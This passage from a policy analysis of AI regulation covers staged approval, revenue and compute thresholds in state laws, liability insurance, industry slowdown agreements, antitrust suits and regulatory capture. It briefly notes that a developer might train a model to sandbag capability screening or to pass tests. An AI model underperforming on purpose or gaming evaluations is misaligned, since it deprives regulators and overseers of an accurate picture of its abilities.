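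Suppose the AI chooses badly for 1 percent of patients. It would write one bad prescription on average among the first 100, and the doctor could stop it. It would write about four among the next 400, and these would reach patients before a doctor reviewed them. That is tolerable for a skin cream, because the usual harm is a rash that clears up when the patient stops using the cream.

The number of patients in each stage also determines what the doctors can learn about the error rate. If they find no errors among the first 100 patients, they can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 3 percent. After 500 patients without an error, they can be equally confident that it is below 0.6 percent. But an error that affects one patient in 10,000 has only a 5 percent chance of appearing among the first 500. Staged approval is therefore a poor safeguard against rare disasters, and it should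 not replace a full review where a single failure could kill many people.

The arrangement adds little work for a newcomer. If each check takes a doctor five minutes, 500 checks take about 42 hours. The stages depend on the number of patients rather than on dates, so a company can't escape supervision by waiting.

The strongest objection is that software changes. An updated model was not used on those 500 patients, and it may fail in new ways. The weekly sample would usually catch a large rise in errors. If the error rate rose to 5 percent, a sample of 50 would include at least one error 92 percent of the time. It would be safer to send the system back to an earlier stage after a major update.

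In theoretical work summarised by Choi and colleagues, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) also propose one policy for limited trials and another for full public release. They find that a tax on expected harm does not produce the best outcome, because a regulator can't observe what a developer believes about the risk.

### Rules that start at a certain size

Three American states have AI laws that place their main duties on the largest frontier developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares the laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audits, the first that any state has required.

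| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

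California and New York require developers to publish a framework only if their annual revenue reaches $500 million. California's law also covers only developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A developer above the computing threshold but with less revenue must still report critical incidents and publish a short report with each new frontier model. Firms that only build products on other companies' models are outside the law, as are nearly all individual developers.

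An exemption for small firms protects market entry. If writing a framework and paying for audits costs $2 million a year, a company at the threshold spends 0.4 percent of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with $5 million in revenue would spend 40 percent. Exempting the start-up sacrifices little safety if it makes an app that summarises emails.

The exemption is harder to defend for small developers with dangerous models. Z.ai's revenue is far below the revenue threshold, yet its GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on Firefox. The computing test has a similar gap. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, needed about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a thirtieth of California's computing threshold. As algorithms improve, more developers will be able to build a dangerous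 model without crossing that threshold.

A better rule would base a firm's paperwork on its size, and base testing for specific dangers on a model's capability. A government laboratory such as CAISI could run those tests for free, so the cost would not keep newcomers out. The main objection is that nobody knows which models need the full tests until someone has tried the models. Quick screening would help, but a developer might train a model to do badly on it. A state also has little power over a foreign developer that posts a model's weights online.

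Ordinary product-safety and data-protection law is better suited to the failures in AI toys and companion apps, and Italy had already used data-protection law against Replika's maker. Lowering the thresholds would not have prevented these failures, because a toy maker does not need a policy on catastrophic risk.

### Making firms pay, and insuring those that can't

Liability leaves entry open and lets firms decide how to be safe, but it barely deters a firm with too few assets to pay for the damage it might cause. Suppose a start-up with $2 million in assets has a 1 percent yearly chance of causing $50 million of damage. Its expected loss is only $20,000 a year, because it can lose no more than its assets. A $150,000 test that halved the risk would save society $250,000 but the firm only $10,000, so the firm would skip it.

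Compulsory insurance can correct this. If an insurer covers the full $50 million and charges a premium equal to the expected damage, the start-up pays $500,000 a year. The same test cuts the premium by $250,000, so the firm now gains $100,000 by running it. The premium is also a barrier to entry, but it rises with the danger. A firm with a one in 10,000 chance of the same accident would pay only $5,000.

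These sums hold only if insurers can tell a careful firm from a careless one. Insurers have few past AI accidents to learn from, so they may charge every firm the same, which would remove the reason to test. They may also refuse to sell cover at all, which would close the market. Shared models add another difficulty, because if 60 legal apps run on one model, a single flaw could bring 60 claims in the same week. American nuclear operators face a version of this problem. They buy private insurance and share the cost of any accident that exceeds it through an industry pool, under a law that also caps what they can owe.

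Lawmakers could instead make the model's provider share the liability when a downstream firm can't pay. The provider would then have a reason to check how its customers use the model before a scandal forces it to. But the provider might also turn away small customers, since an unknown start-up adds a lot of risk for little revenue.

Lawmakers also have to decide whether obeying a safety rule should protect a firm in court. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says it should not in an essay quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei wants firms to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, though he regards liability as necessary but not sufficient. Schwartzstein and Shleifer's argument about court errors supports protecting firms that comply, since this would encourage entry. A reasonable compromise would be partial protection for small harms and none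 for catastrophic ones.

### The proposals to slow down together

None of these remedies directly removes the fear that a rival will press ahead. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that developers slow down together. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day.

*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes three steps in the plan. First, developers would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors work inside large American banks. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on checkpoints, so that a model with a certain dangerous ability could go no further until it met certain safety conditions. The last step is a worldwide agreement with inspections. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting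 for anyone else, and OpenAI followed. Mowshowitz reports that neither has yet provided the full access it promised, partly to protect its intellectual property.

Six technology executives, including Amodei and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord on 29 September. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the accord's four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord has no legal force and contains no request to slow down.

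OpenAI and Anthropic each published a more detailed plan on 30 November. OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. It would measure progress partly by perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed eight days earlier (*OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, 2026). Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that a model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and one that always gave it one half would have a perplexity of 2. Better predictions mean lower perplexity, so an agreed limit would be a minimum value.

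Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between developers and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, so a developer could stay within the limit while its models became much more capable. OpenAI also does not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a firm that broke the agreement.

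Amodei's November plan relies on law instead. Public agencies or licensed testers could block a model's training or release, and a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. Diario TI adds that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

### The lawsuit and the antitrust waiver

An agreement between competitors to improve their products more slowly may be illegal in the United States. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement of this kind, seeking triple damages and an order to end it. They argue that the law doesn't let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They don't object to a company slowing down on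 its own, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports rather than leaked documents. In September, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law for some safety conversations, and Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs use the request as proof that the companies knew of the legal risk, and Altman's reply as proof of intent. The suit may fail, since praising a rival's essay is not obviously an agreement, but it gives every company's lawyers a reason to advise against asking for a waiver.

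According to Holland & Knight, the outcome of such a case depends largely on how a court classifies the agreement. American courts treat an agreement that only restricts output as illegal whatever its purpose, so a safety motive would probably not save it, but they judge joint projects by weighing the benefits against the harms. Firms that promise to slow down together therefore take a much greater legal risk than firms that fund safety research together but set their own timetables. Firms can also use outside evaluators without making any agreement with competitors.

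Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have asked whether the requested antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". Most antitrust experts consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what the law already allows. Guidance is the better place to start because it would protect useful talks about accidents and test methods without letting firms agree on how fast to improve their products.

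### When a joint slowdown would last

Firms would make some slowdowns without enforcement. Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms choosing their speed shows how high the risk must be for this to happen. Suppose again that profits grow by 4 percent a year if both firms race and by 2 percent if both keep to the speed of safety research, half of full speed (g = 0.5). The 4 percent is the 10 percentage points that a firm's own progress adds (α) minus the 6 that its rival's progress subtracts (β). Suppose also that the annual risk is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety research.

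- **Below (1 − g)(α − β), or 2 percent,** a slowdown collapses. Racing adds 2 points of growth even if the rival races too, which is worth more than the safety it costs.
- **Between 2 and 5 percent,** both racing and slowing down are stable. Each firm will keep to the slower pace if it expects the other to, and will race if it does not.
- **Above (1 − g)α, or 5 percent,** racing is no longer stable. Even a firm whose rival always races gains by slowing for a while, because the growth it gives up is worth less than the disaster risk it avoids.

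An agreement is most useful in the middle range, where the firms need reassurance more than punishment. Below 2 percent, a slower pace might still be best for society, but only an outside authority could hold the firms to it.

Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If the research moved at three quarters of full speed, the two limits would fall to 1 and 2.5 percent. Governments can fund it without granting an antitrust waiver or keeping anyone out of the market.

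How quickly rivals can see each other's progress matters most when the risk is only just high enough to sustain a slowdown. If profits a year away count for about 10 percent less than profits today, and the annual risk is 2.1 percent, the slowdown lasts only when each firm sees the other's progress with a delay of no more than about five months. At 3 percent risk, the limit is nearly five years. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay, which is a good reason to begin with that part of Amodei's plan.

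The model has two firms and no entrants, so it leaves out easy entry, the biggest threat to a real agreement. Moonshot is about three months behind the leading closed models. If the American leaders stopped for six months and Moonshot did not, the most capable public model might soon belong to a company outside the agreement. Moonshot would probably slow down too, since followers learn partly from the leaders' models, but nobody knows by how much.

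### How German carmakers used their agreement

Firms that are allowed to coordinate on safety may agree to provide less of it. In 2021, the European Commission found that BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen had colluded to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned exhaust gases. The cleaning system uses a fluid that neutralises nitrogen oxides, and the three companies agreed to keep the fluid tanks small. *Colluding against Environmental Regulation* (Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the tanks held 16 litres on average, 13 litres less than the cars needed to meet the legal emissions limit.

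Each missing litre saved about €42, and buyers valued the extra boot space at €231. Together, the small tanks were worth nearly €800 per car to makers and buyers, while other people breathed the pollution. Alé-Chilet and colleagues estimate the net loss to society at between €1.57 billion and €5.57 billion.

The carmakers gained by colluding because cheating was less risky when the others did it too. Competition had protected the public by making it dangerous to cheat alone, since a lone cheat would have stood out and an honest rival could have reported it. When all three broke the rule together, none had a reason to report the others, they could share any damage to their reputations, and a government might hesitate to punish much of its car industry. By one of the study's two methods, the whole industry would have obeyed the limit if the three had not colluded.

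AI developers could agree to weaken their safeguards. The OpenAI and Anthropic researchers who criticised xAI over Grok 4 might have kept quiet if all three companies had agreed to delay their safety reports. An antitrust waiver for "safety conversations" in general could protect such an agreement. Any permission to coordinate should therefore cover only agreements that strengthen safeguards, and the firms should have to publish the terms and let a regulator attend the talks.

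### Do incumbents want rules that keep rivals out?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms often seek regulation because it keeps newcomers out. *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, Chilson's 2025 testimony to Congress, applies this argument to AI and adds that compliance costs fall hardest on small and new firms.

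Some facts about the 2026 proposals support the suspicion. All six signatories of the White House accord lead large companies, and they will meet regularly to set standards, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, nearly twice Z.ai's 2025 revenue. If a law required every developer to buy evaluation on that scale, few newcomers could afford to compete. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead when it proposed slowing the race.

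Supporters of common rules reply that without them, a careful firm falls behind its competitors. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI says that pausing work on its most capable models in September put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that shared standards would let developers be cautious without losing ground. Two firms face the same race in Choi and colleagues' model, where a rule that kept both products off the market for a period left both better off.

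Both arguments can be true of the same rule, so its design is a better guide to its effects than the motives of the firms that support it. A limit on how capable any model may be narrows the leader's advantage, because followers can keep working until they reach it. The same happens in Fudenberg and Koh's slowdown, where the leader holds back while the follower catches up. An incumbent that supports a rule of this kind is giving up some of its lead. A limit on how fast every firm may improve instead favours whoever is already ahead.

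Rules also favour rich developers when they make every developer spend the same sum. Publicly funded tests avoid this problem. Chilson prefers to resist all new rules, which would keep entry easy but leave nobody to protect people who never chose the product.

### Matching the remedy to the problem

More than one row of the table may apply to the same product. For example, an open-weight model from a small developer could need testing because of what it can do, and insurance because the developer could not pay damages.

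| What has gone wrong | Remedy to try first | Effect on entry | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers want safety but can't judge it | Independent tests with published results | Small, and may help unknown firms that do well | Developers may train their products to pass the tests |
| Makers don't pay for harm to outsiders | Liability, with compulsory insurance for firms that could not pay | A cost that rises with the danger | Insurers can't yet price AI risks well |
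| One failure could do vast harm that nobody can undo | Approval before release | Large, unless the authority pays for the review | Useful products arrive late or never |
| Harm appears only in use, and the maker can stop it | Staged approval | Small | Early stages miss rare harms, and updates change the product |
| Small developers can build dangerous models | Duties based on capability, with size deciding only the paperwork | Small for most firms | Capability is hard to measure in advance |
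| Being first brings too large a reward | Rules that make it easier to switch supplier | Makes entry easier | Governments have few tools of this kind |
| Firms would slow down if their rivals did | Outside evaluators, then public limits on capability | Small if followers may catch up and evaluation is affordable | Firms outside the agreement may keep going |
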